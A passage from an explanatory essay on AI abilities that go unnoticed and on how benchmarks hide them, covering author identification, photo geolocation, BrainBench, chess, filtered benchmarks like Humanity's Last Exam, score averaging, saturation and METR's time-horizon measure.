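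Other writers got similar results. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) reports that Claude reliably identified him from a description of a wrestling move that he had written the day before, so it cannot have been in the training data. He warns that Claude sometimes needs encouragement because the request comes close to a breach of privacy. The columnist Megan McArdle needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to be identified, according to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026). Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports another success, but it is weaker evidence because the passage came from a book published in 2019 and may have been in the training data.

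Another of Piper's readers proposed that the model names her because she is known for testing models this way. A model that has read about her tests might guess "Kelsey Piper" whenever it is asked to identify the author of prose roughly like hers. Her own results lend this some support. When she entered messages by a friend with little public writing, one of Claude's guesses was Piper. She took this as a sign that friends share habits of style, but it could also mean that Claude guesses her name too readily. The explanation fits Stevens and McArdle less well. It could be tested by giving the model hundreds of passages by other people, in Piper's style and on her subjects, and counting how often it names her.

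Nobody has published such a count, so the rate of false identifications is unknown. A more controlled study, *Better Call Claude*, tested whether four language models could find the sentences where one author takes over from another. The models beat the baselines suggested by the organisers of a competition on this task, partly by using style rather than subject matter. This suggests that models are sensitive to style, but it falls far short of showing that they can name one writer among thousands.

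Claude's explanation of how it recognised Piper does not reveal its method. The explanation was partly that effective altruists, members of a charity movement she writes about, famously love the film in her review. She doubts that they do. She thinks the models detect habits in her prose that neither she nor they can describe, and then produce made-up deductions to explain the result.

Piper's editor could probably pick her draft out of a pile of drafts by ten colleagues. Claude had no list of candidates, and it is hard to believe that any person knows the styles of enough writers to do the same without one. Claude is therefore probably superhuman in the range of authors it can recognise. It is not known whether it recognises any one author better than that author's friends do.

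### Where was this photograph taken?

In spring 2025, users of o3, then a new OpenAI model, noticed that it could often work out where a photograph was taken. Many people do this for fun in GeoGuessr, a game in which they see a street-level view and mark where they think it is on a world map. Closer guesses score more points.

Leaks are a serious risk here because cameras store hidden data with a picture, often including its coordinates, and a chat product may know roughly where its user lives. For *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, chose one picture from Google Street View and four old photographs that he had never put online. He used re-saved screenshots to remove the hidden data, flipped them left to right to make them harder to match with Street View, and included only one picture of a place within a thousand miles of his home.

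Sam Patterson, a competitive GeoGuessr player just below the top division, made the most direct comparison by playing against o3. Willison reports in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that o3 narrowly outscored him over five rounds. Patterson's guesses were closer in three rounds, but o3 won on points because it beat him by wider margins in the other two. Patterson also planted false coordinates in some pictures. o3 detected that they pointed to Bangkok while the scene looked like coffee country in the Andes, and did not use them.

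Patterson's other observations make the result less clear. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* reports that in one round o3 searched the web and found a site that named the town. After about 20 rounds, Patterson rated o3 as comparable to a Master-level player or better, though much slower. He added in the discussion under *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and entertaining* that o3 had once named the exact start of a hiking trail and that, when he asked, its reply referred to information that he lived nearby.

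Ordinary users had mixed success. One reader whose results appear in Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* tried five photographs. The model got one exactly right, put another in the correct country and placed a third on the wrong continent. It spent over five minutes on a shop name that a person would have read at a glance. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, o3 was much less likely to solve hard pictures without the very long prompt Piper wrote for the purpose.

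The ability is real, since o3 showed it with clean, unpublished photographs and in rounds without a web search. But five rounds against one player cannot show that o3 was better than strong players, let alone the best. It was very probably better than the average person, who would struggle to tell one Andean valley from another. Someone who had never watched a good player might mistake that for superhuman performance.

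### Predicting the results of experiments

Neuroscientists seldom have to predict a study's result before reading it. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) introduced a benchmark called BrainBench that tests this ability. Each item pairs an original abstract from a recent issue of the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version in which the finding has been changed. Experts chose the version they thought was real and stated how confident they were.

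The researchers computed each model's perplexity on the original and altered versions and counted the less surprising one as its choice, so the models did not have to answer a question. In one item, the original had a perplexity of 1.46 and the altered version 2.17, so the model scored a point. Language models beat the experts and, like them, were right more often when they were more confident. A model that the team had trained further on neuroscience papers did better still. Models without this extra training had already beaten the experts, so the ability existed before anybody had a test for it.

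Perplexity depends on everything in a text, not only the science. An altered sentence might read slightly less naturally than the original, which would raise its perplexity even for a model that knew nothing about neurons. The original would also have lower perplexity if the model had seen the published abstract during training, which is why it matters that the abstracts were recent. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text with its order reversed also excelled at BrainBench. It concludes that language models learn patterns of any kind, whether or not the text has the structure of human language. If so, a good score is not evidence that a model thinks through an experiment as a scientist would.

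Of these cases, BrainBench has the strongest comparison with humans, because the researchers scored experts on the same items as the models. The models were better than the experts at telling a true result from an altered one. BrainBench does not measure the harder task of forecasting an experiment that nobody has run yet, with no pair of answers to choose from.

### A contrasting case: chess

On 18 September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model not trained specifically to play games. That evening, Slatton (2023), a programmer, announced that it played chess at a rating of about 1800, the level of a good club player. The model beat the chess program Stockfish set to a rating of 1700, lost respectably at 2000, and made no illegal moves.

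This was a surprise because Slatton had earlier tried to make GPT-4 play chess and concluded that it could not. He had expected a rating of around 1000, but GPT-4 lost badly even to a program that looked only one move ahead. The new model, which simply continues a text, played well, so he now suspected that GPT-4 had played badly because of the extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant. The post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* had estimated ChatGPT's rating at about 1000 with the right prompt, but was later corrected to say that this was too low.

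*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) explains why people noticed that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play chess. Programs had beaten the best players for decades, but their designers had given them the rules and the aim of the game, whereas this model had learned chess from text. Willison (2024) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-4's training data included chess games, and only those by players rated 1800 or higher. That may also explain the skill of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model. The skill was still a puzzle more than a year later, when the blogger Dynomight tested a range of language models against Stockfish. *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (Hackaday, 2024) reports that only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well.

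A chess rating of 1800 is far from superhuman, and people discovered this ability in less than a day. Chess has a rating system, free opponents at every level and many people who test each new model on it. An ability with none of these can go unnoticed for much longer.

### What the cases have in common

People rarely do most of these tasks because they already have the answer. A doctor knows a patient's sex, an editor sees the byline, a photographer remembers the trip, and a scientist reads the results instead of guessing them. Few people train for these tasks or take exams in them, so there are no human scores to compare a machine with, and few people think to test a machine on them. GeoGuessr is an exception because people practice and compete at it, and its players came closest to matching the machine.

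These abilities are easy to confirm once someone tests for them, because the correct answers are already in medical records, bylines or published papers. Researchers can score thousands of attempts without paying an expert to mark them. Poplin's team could test predictions of sex on 12,026 British patients because each patient's sex was on file.

Early failures also discouraged people from looking for these abilities. Slatton's attempt with GPT-4 seemed to show that such models could not play chess. Before the work on chest X-rays, researchers had reported that a network trained to grade arthritis in knee X-rays could not identify the patients' race. Each result was about one system, but people can easily mistake such a result for a fact about AI in general.

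### The abilities that nobody has found

This list can only include abilities that somebody eventually noticed, so it doesn't show how many remain unnoticed. If ten abilities went unnoticed at first and people had a 50% chance of finding each one, the expected number of discoveries would be five. It would also be five if there had been 500 such abilities and a 1% chance of finding each. Adding more examples to the list doesn't help distinguish these cases, because the examples contain no information about the chance of finding an ability.

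The number of overlooked abilities could be estimated the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many fish in a second catch are marked. Two independent searches for overlooked abilities, which could be automated, would allow the same calculation. If one search found 20 abilities and another found 10, with five in common, the estimate would be 20 × 10 / 5 = 40. This would probably be too low, because conspicuous abilities would turn up in both searches and obscure ones in neither. The discoveries described in this section cannot be used for such an estimate because they did not come from systematic searches.

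The list also favours abilities that can be checked against a recorded answer and that make a good story. An ability to judge which of two friendships will last, for instance, would be hard to discover because hardly anyone keeps the necessary records. Published accounts of the authorship tests are likely to favour successes. Columnists have published enough for a model to learn their style, and they have readers to tell when it recognises them. A person whom Claude fails to recognise has less to write about, although Piper did report her failures with friends who publish little.

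The known delays in discovery have a related bias, because an ability that takes 20 years to notice cannot yet appear on a list of what models from 2020 could do. Any average of these delays is therefore too short, especially for recent systems, and the speed of the chess discovery is weak evidence of how long other discoveries will take.

Selective reporting can also exaggerate what machines can do. Researchers who try many predictions and publish only the successful ones make images seem to contain more hidden information than they do. Poplin and colleagues avoided this by reporting their weak results as well as their strong ones. Their networks predicted sex and age well, but the AUC for smoking was only 0.71, and the predictions accounted for just 13% of the variation in body-mass index and 9% in a standard measure of long-term blood sugar.

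## Who chooses the tasks, and what do averages hide?

No benchmark can include every task, so designers have to choose, and they mostly choose tasks that people find difficult or useful, such as exam questions, programming jobs and medical diagnoses. Some then discard the items that current models already answer correctly, and most combine the results into one number. There are good reasons for each step, but each can hide something that a system does better than people.

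### Tests made with people in mind

Exams for people leave out whatever no person can do. No school asks its pupils to memorise a telephone directory in one minute, because they would all fail and the teacher would learn nothing. Researchers who give the same exams to AI systems therefore won't find out whether a system can do it. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, list the use of benchmarks meant for humans as one of five human-centred assumptions that may hold back work on language models.

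Human standards also affect how researchers interpret the tests they run. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses the term "anthropocentric bias" for judging models by human standards without good reason to think those standards apply, and for refusing to recognise an ability that works differently from ours. The paper describes two neglected forms of this bias, auxiliary oversight and mechanistic chauvinism.

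Auxiliary oversight means assuming that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something incidental to the test may have caused the failure. For example, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects, as in "The keys that the man near the doors holds are rusty". The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When Lampinen then put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the ones in the human test.

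Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a model has no real competence if it gets the right answers by a method humans don't use. Millière and Rathkopf accept that a model that only looks up memorised sums cannot add, because it would fail on any sum outside its table. But a model with a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person would do it that way.

One objection is that people are the right yardstick because human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, not as conditions a model must meet. They expect researchers to eventually find categories that fit models better. Their view does not give benchmark designers a way to find an ability that has no human counterpart.

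A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to tell why a model failed. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet. People did about as well as before, but GPT models did much worse. Webb's team replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in a list, which the models could not do reliably without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap, because people can look back at the shuffled alphabet as they work. However, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* reports that models also did worse than people on most variants of number-grid and story puzzles, and comparing two stories takes little counting.

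### Underclaiming

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, uses "underclaiming" for a related habit among researchers, who often describe the best systems as much less capable than they are. One cause is that studies of a model's weaknesses usually appear long after the model does. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that automatic changes to reading-comprehension items fooled the best systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 39 out of 100 on one set of altered items, and a 2019 system scored 69. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as a limitation of current systems.

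Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference. None of them studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which Google released in 2018. On one common-sense test, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model scored 96%. A reader of these papers would compare the successes of the newest models with the failures of much older ones.

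Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He sees less need for such a rule about successes because developers usually preserve them in the next generation of models but try to remove failures.

The main counterargument is that exaggerating AI's abilities does more damage than understating them. Bowman agrees that hype is a serious problem, citing a well-known paper that claimed machine translation had reached human parity. Some researchers may be tempted to stress limitations to discourage companies from deploying harmful systems. Bowman expects this to backfire, because a company that can see its system working will stop listening to people who say it doesn't, including when they warn about real harms. Mitchell worries more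 about overstated abilities and argues that benchmark scores rarely predict what models can do in the real world. The two positions are compatible, because a field can read too much into both high and low scores.

### Keeping only the items that models fail

Suppose a designer has 1,000 tasks. A model solves 800 of them, and on those 800 it easily beats a group of people, who solve only 400. Of the 200 tasks that the model fails, the people solve 150. The designer wants a hard test, so she keeps only the tasks that the model fails:

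| Tasks kept | Model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80% | 55% |
| The 200 that the model fails | 0% | 75% |
| The 450 that people fail | 89% | 0% |

The model is well ahead on the full set, but anyone who sees only the second row will think it is hopeless. The third row makes people look bad in the same way.

Bowman makes this point about adversarial test sets. If a model ever makes a mistake, someone can build a test on which it scores zero, and similar models will also do badly on that test. Even a careful person could score zero, because some questions about language are matters of judgement, and a designer could select the ones on which that person disagrees with the majority. He therefore regards absolute scores on such tests as meaningless measures of ability, which leaves open whether the tests can rank models against each other.

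The best-known filtered benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions on specialised subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which introduces the exam, explains that models were already scoring above 90% on popular tests. According to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers removed any question that an AI answered correctly during testing. The low scores at launch therefore resulted from the design. The filter also tends to keep questions with a faulty answer key, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail.

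The exam does not measure how far AI is behind humans, because its designers removed the questions that models could answer, and it covers so many specialisms that hardly anyone could answer most of the rest. Some people nevertheless interpreted the scores that way. In an article by Texas A&M (2026), a contributor to the exam called it "one of the clearest assessments of the gap between AI and human intelligence" and said that the gap remained wide. Removing those questions also has less effect as models change. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools.

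### Humanity's First Exam

A team at Google recently took the opposite approach and built a test from questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 18 models on 544 items. One item is a picture of coffee mugs, and the task is to count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them.

The team tried each candidate question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong, a much weaker filter than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. The team also required that the question need no expertise and that a wrong answer look absurd. They then wrote variants of each question by changing details such as names or layout. The finished exam has 136 families, each with an original question and three variants.

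The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the items correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues were more interested in consistency, so they collected six answers to each item and calculated the probability that four of them, drawn at random, would all be correct. This probability is 1 if all six answers are correct, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and zero otherwise. A family's score is the product of the probabilities for its four items, so a single wrong answer out of 24 lowers it from 100% to 33%. On this measure the best five models averaged 86%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 19%.

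The researchers present the difference as a gap between what models can do and what they do reliably, which is not quite right for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It answered 97.8% of items correctly on one try and 97.9% when allowed four, so almost all its errors came from about a dozen items that it got wrong every time. On average across the 18 models, items a model always gets wrong account for roughly half of the lost consistency, and varying answers to the same item account for the rest.

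Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mostly because models misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. This figure is partly due to the mix of items, 58% of which include a picture. But extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures. Switching Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its consistency from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following items, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

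Four people tried each of the exam's original questions once, without tools, and answered 90.8% correctly. The best five models scored higher on a single try, even though the questions were chosen because earlier models had failed them. The comparison is imperfect because people did not try the variants, but the models did about equally well on originals and variants.

People's consistency is unknown. If they made errors at the same rate on every item, an accuracy of 90.8% would give them only a 21% chance of getting 16 answers right in a row. This estimate is probably too low, since the same calculation gives 70% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated in a few items. Still, the exam gives no reason to think that people would be more consistent than the best models.

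A second filter removed many questions on which models might have done better than people. Kelly and colleagues dropped 64 of 315 original questions because fewer than three of the four people had solved them. This made sense for a test of easy tasks, but the tasks that are easy for people differ from those that are easy for models. Across the candidate questions, people were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the tasks on which models were least accurate. Only two families of logical deduction questions remain in the exam.

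Google is also running a public contest to extend the exam. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the contest offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. Entrants therefore have no reason to submit tasks that a model does exceptionally well.

### How a total hides strengths

An average can hide a strength even when the test includes it. Suppose a test covers ten equally weighted skills and scores each out of 100, where 100 is the level of a human expert. A system that is far better than any expert at three of the skills can score only 100 on each of them. If it scores 50 on each of the other seven, its average is (3 × 100 + 7 × 50) / 10 = 65.

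Suppose a test averages a system's scores on ten skills, each capped at 100. A system that scores 100 on three skills and 50 on the other seven averages 65. A system that scores 65 on every skill has the same average, although it is below expert level on all of them. If the first system became ten times better at its three best skills, its average would still be 65. If it improved from 50 to 60 on the other seven, its average would rise to 72. Once a skill's score reaches the cap, further improvement in that skill does not change the average.

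Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a scale of this kind. They divide intelligence into ten abilities from a leading theory of human cognition, and each contributes up to 10% of the total. A score of 100% means matching a well-educated adult who is highly proficient in all ten. These are their results for two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
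|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a later model that proved famous theorems would score no higher. The cap is easiest to see in the speed scores, which combine ten tests worth 1% each. Both models get the full 1% for reading speed. They can process a long book far faster than any person, but a model that read only as fast as an educated adult would also get 1%.

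Hendrycks and colleagues designed their scale to measure human-level AI, not superhuman ability, and they say that current AI is far smarter than people at some specific tasks. Quoting GPT-5's total of 57% as if it described everything the model could do is therefore a mistake. The researchers warn that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities with it.

They mainly worry about hidden weaknesses. A system could score 90% in total without being able to store any new memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes the same objection to equal weights. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The system in the example above would get about 62 instead of 65. If one of its scores of 50 fell to zero, its geometric mean would also be zero,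 while its ordinary average would still be 60. The geometric mean makes weaknesses more visible, but it still doesn't show strengths above the cap.

Even without a cap on scores, an average can hide strengths by mixing them with weaknesses. *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine small visual cues into a whole, has twelve groups of puzzles. The best model scored 88% on one group, where people averaged 71%, and 18% on another, where people averaged 89%. Only seven people took part, so the exact human figures are uncertain, but the second difference is too large to be due to luck.

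*HumanVQA* (2026) compared models' answers to individual questions about pictures with the most common human answer. Each model got between 32 and 71 questions right that people got wrong. The eleven strongest models all solved 18 questions that at most half the people answered correctly. Each question had only four to nine human responses per viewing condition, so some of the human errors may be due to chance. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better than people overall, since it missed 28 questions that they got right but correctly answered more than 28 that they got wrong.

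### Why testers use averages and look for weaknesses

Averages are popular partly because single results are unreliable. If a system's true accuracy is 80%, its score on ten items will typically be off by about 13 percentage points, but its score on 1,000 items by only about one. An average chosen in advance also keeps people from picking out flattering results.

The case for testing weaknesses is that many jobs fail if any step fails. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 20-step job without error only about 67% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest part. They also argue that strengths can disguise weaknesses. For example, a model that can't form new memories may seem to remember earlier work because its users supply a long record of it each time.

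A weakness in one model often appears in others. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures on tasks that require intuition about pictures. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Developers can learn a great deal from a collection of such failures, but it is misleading to treat it as a representative sample of what the models can do.

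### Searching for abilities nobody thought to test

Another approach is to have an AI system invent the tasks. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, give one model the role of "scientist" and have it explore the abilities of a "subject", which may be another model or a copy of itself. The search begins with a few trivial tasks and repeats four steps:

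1. The scientist receives a random selection of the tasks found so far and proposes a new kind of task. It writes the instructions and a way of marking the answers as computer code.
2. It checks its proposal for errors and adjusts the difficulty to how easily the subject solves it.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar existing tasks and discards it if it is not interestingly new.
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The program records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

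A simple program marks tasks that have one correct answer, and a language model judges the others. Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o as both scientist and subject. This produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, from code and puzzles to legal interpretation, for about $0.10 per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, a variant the researchers could not find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

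Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic marker mostly agreed with human judgements, with an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 combines the share of answers marked correct that really are correct with the share of correct answers that the marker accepts. A perfect marker scores 1.) The marker was slightly too generous, and it agreed less with people on tasks they rated very difficult. This seriously limits its use for finding superhuman abilities, because many of them would be in such tasks, where it is also harder to know whether the human reviewers are right.

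The search was far from complete, since about a fifth of the proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds. The results also depended on which model acted as the scientist and invented the tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 invented 2,873 tasks for GPT-4o, in 46 groups. Some were unusual, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echoes. The fish-counting method needs two searches of the same subject, which these provide, but both scientists learned from similar human writing and are likely to overlook some of the same things.

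This method could not have found every ability that people overlooked. Its tasks were text with a single reply, and no written question would have revealed that a network could learn to tell a patient's sex from an image of the retina. The method also tests what a model can do, but not whether people can do it better. To look for superhuman abilities, researchers would have to give people the same tasks, which would cost much more than ten cents each. They could reduce the cost by starting with tasks that the model solves every time and that a simple program can mark.

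## What happens when a test is too easy?

If a model solves every task in a benchmark every time, the benchmark can't show how good the model is. Strong systems all score close to the maximum, so large differences in ability produce only small differences in score. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. Tasks that a model always solves are still a sensible place to look for superhuman ability.

### Half the errors, one point apart

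Suppose one system answers 98% of questions correctly and another 99%. The second makes half as many errors, which matters to anyone who has to find and fix them. But on a benchmark of 500 items, the first will make about ten errors and the second about five, and chance can easily hide such a small difference.

The standard error measures how far a score typically differs from the true success rate by chance. For a success rate *p* and *n* items, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.63 percentage points for the first system and 0.44 for the second. The standard error of the gap between their scores is √(0.63² + 0.44²), or about 0.8 points. The true gap is only 1.3 times as large, and researchers usually want a gap of about twice the standard error before they call it real. The better system would tie or lose in roughly one test out of eight.

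Harder items make the same advantage much easier to see. In each column below, the second system makes half as many errors as the first:

| | 500 easy items | 500 hard items | 50 hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rates | 98% and 99% | 60% and 80% | 60% and 80% |
| Gap | 1 point | 20 points | 20 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.8 points | 2.8 points | 8.9 points |
| Gap ÷ standard error | 1.3 | 7.1 | 2.2 |

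Fifty hard items reveal the difference better than 500 easy ones. Adding easy items also works, but the testers would need about 2,300 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the one-point gap.

### How common is saturation?

Many benchmarks have reached this state. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark on subjects from law to genetics. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, after which AI companies stopped reporting the results. Scores cannot legitimately rise much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

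In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 60 text benchmarks and recorded 14 properties of each, such as age, size and answer format. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the highest that seems attainable. The definition doesn't use human scores, because a test can still rank models long after they have overtaken people.

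One study of 60 benchmarks measured saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap. It converted this ratio, *R*, into an index, exp(−*R*²), which is 1 when the top five models are tied and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classed as high or very high saturation.

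That count depends heavily on one technical choice. Some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items, which would make their standard errors tiny, so Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. A 500-item benchmark then counts as having about 22. If its best and fifth-best models score 99% and 98%, the index is 0.93 ("very high"), whereas counting all 500 items would give 0.18 ("low"). When the researchers recalculated the index using every item, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although their ranking hardly changed. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

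The index also ignores how high the scores are. Five models that all score about 20% produce a high index, even though they fail most of the test. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. A new kind of model may make such a benchmark useful again.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, while larger ones and those written by experts tended to be less so. Part of the effect of size comes from how the index is calculated, because more items mean a smaller standard error. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were not clearly more or less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Keeping the test items private also made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks were private, too few to show that privacy doesn't help.

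A benchmark can go from too hard to too easy in little more than a year. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 the technology site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that every earlier model had failed. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 could rank the best models well only during the months in between, because a test shows little about which model is better when they all fail, or all solve, nearly every problem.

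### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR, a nonprofit, built a test with a much wider range of difficulty. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering and take a person anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) used these tasks to introduce the time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Lee, GPT-4 had a time horizon of four minutes and GPT-5 had one of about three hours.

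METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. It runs the model six times on every task, and a program marks the results. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

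The number *a* is higher for more capable models, and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when log₂ *t* equals *a*/*b*. If *a* is 3, *b* is 0.5 and *t* is in minutes, then log₂ *t* is 6 and the horizon is 64 minutes. This model would complete a 16-minute task 73% of the time and a 256-minute task 27% of the time.

A horizon of 64 minutes refers to how long the tasks take people. Models typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of that length, and the model's chance of success varies between them. On tasks of roughly GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

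### Why the estimate became so loose

METR's test has no maximum score, so a ceiling effect shows up as uncertainty in the estimate instead. To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs long tasks that the model fails as well as shorter ones that it completes. Without enough failures, many curves fit the results about equally well, and some of them cross 50% at very long task lengths.

This happened in February 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower limit is less than half the estimate and the upper limit is more than five times the estimate, so the test gave some confidence that the model was not much worse than estimated but could not rule out that it was far better. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering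 tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

METR's Joel Becker put the estimate at 14.5 hours and told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved it to about eight or 20 hours. That figure may date from before March, when METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

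Running the model more often on the same tasks would not have made the estimate much tighter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A seventh attempt usually has the same result as the first six, so a tighter estimate requires new tasks.

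### The November 2026 update

METR added longer tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on work related to AI research and development (R&D). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold per year.

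The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), it changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If the human times were all too long by the same factor, correcting them would shrink every horizon by that factor but leave the doubling time unchanged. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time. This could happen if, for example, METR had found stronger programmers for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for such an error.

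The update also included tasks that need judgement, where no program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, but rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Presumably a design can narrowly pass the bar and still not be one METR would use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

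These tasks were not too easy, and a test of coding alone would have been misleading about how well models do research. The gap between the two kinds of task may have at least two causes. Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when nobody can quickly say what a correct answer is. Judgement tasks also depend on human markers, whose standards may differ from the models' without being better. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

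### Are all hours equally hard?

The time horizon is only as meaningful as the link between human time and difficulty for AI. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models from METR's data. They fitted a flexible curve to the relation between time and difficulty and checked its predictions on tasks left out of the fit.

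Difficulty hardly rose as task length went from two minutes to 30, but outside that range it rose about as steadily as METR assumed. A 20-minute task was not much harder for the models than a three-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The flexible curve predicted success better on average by all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used, and most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

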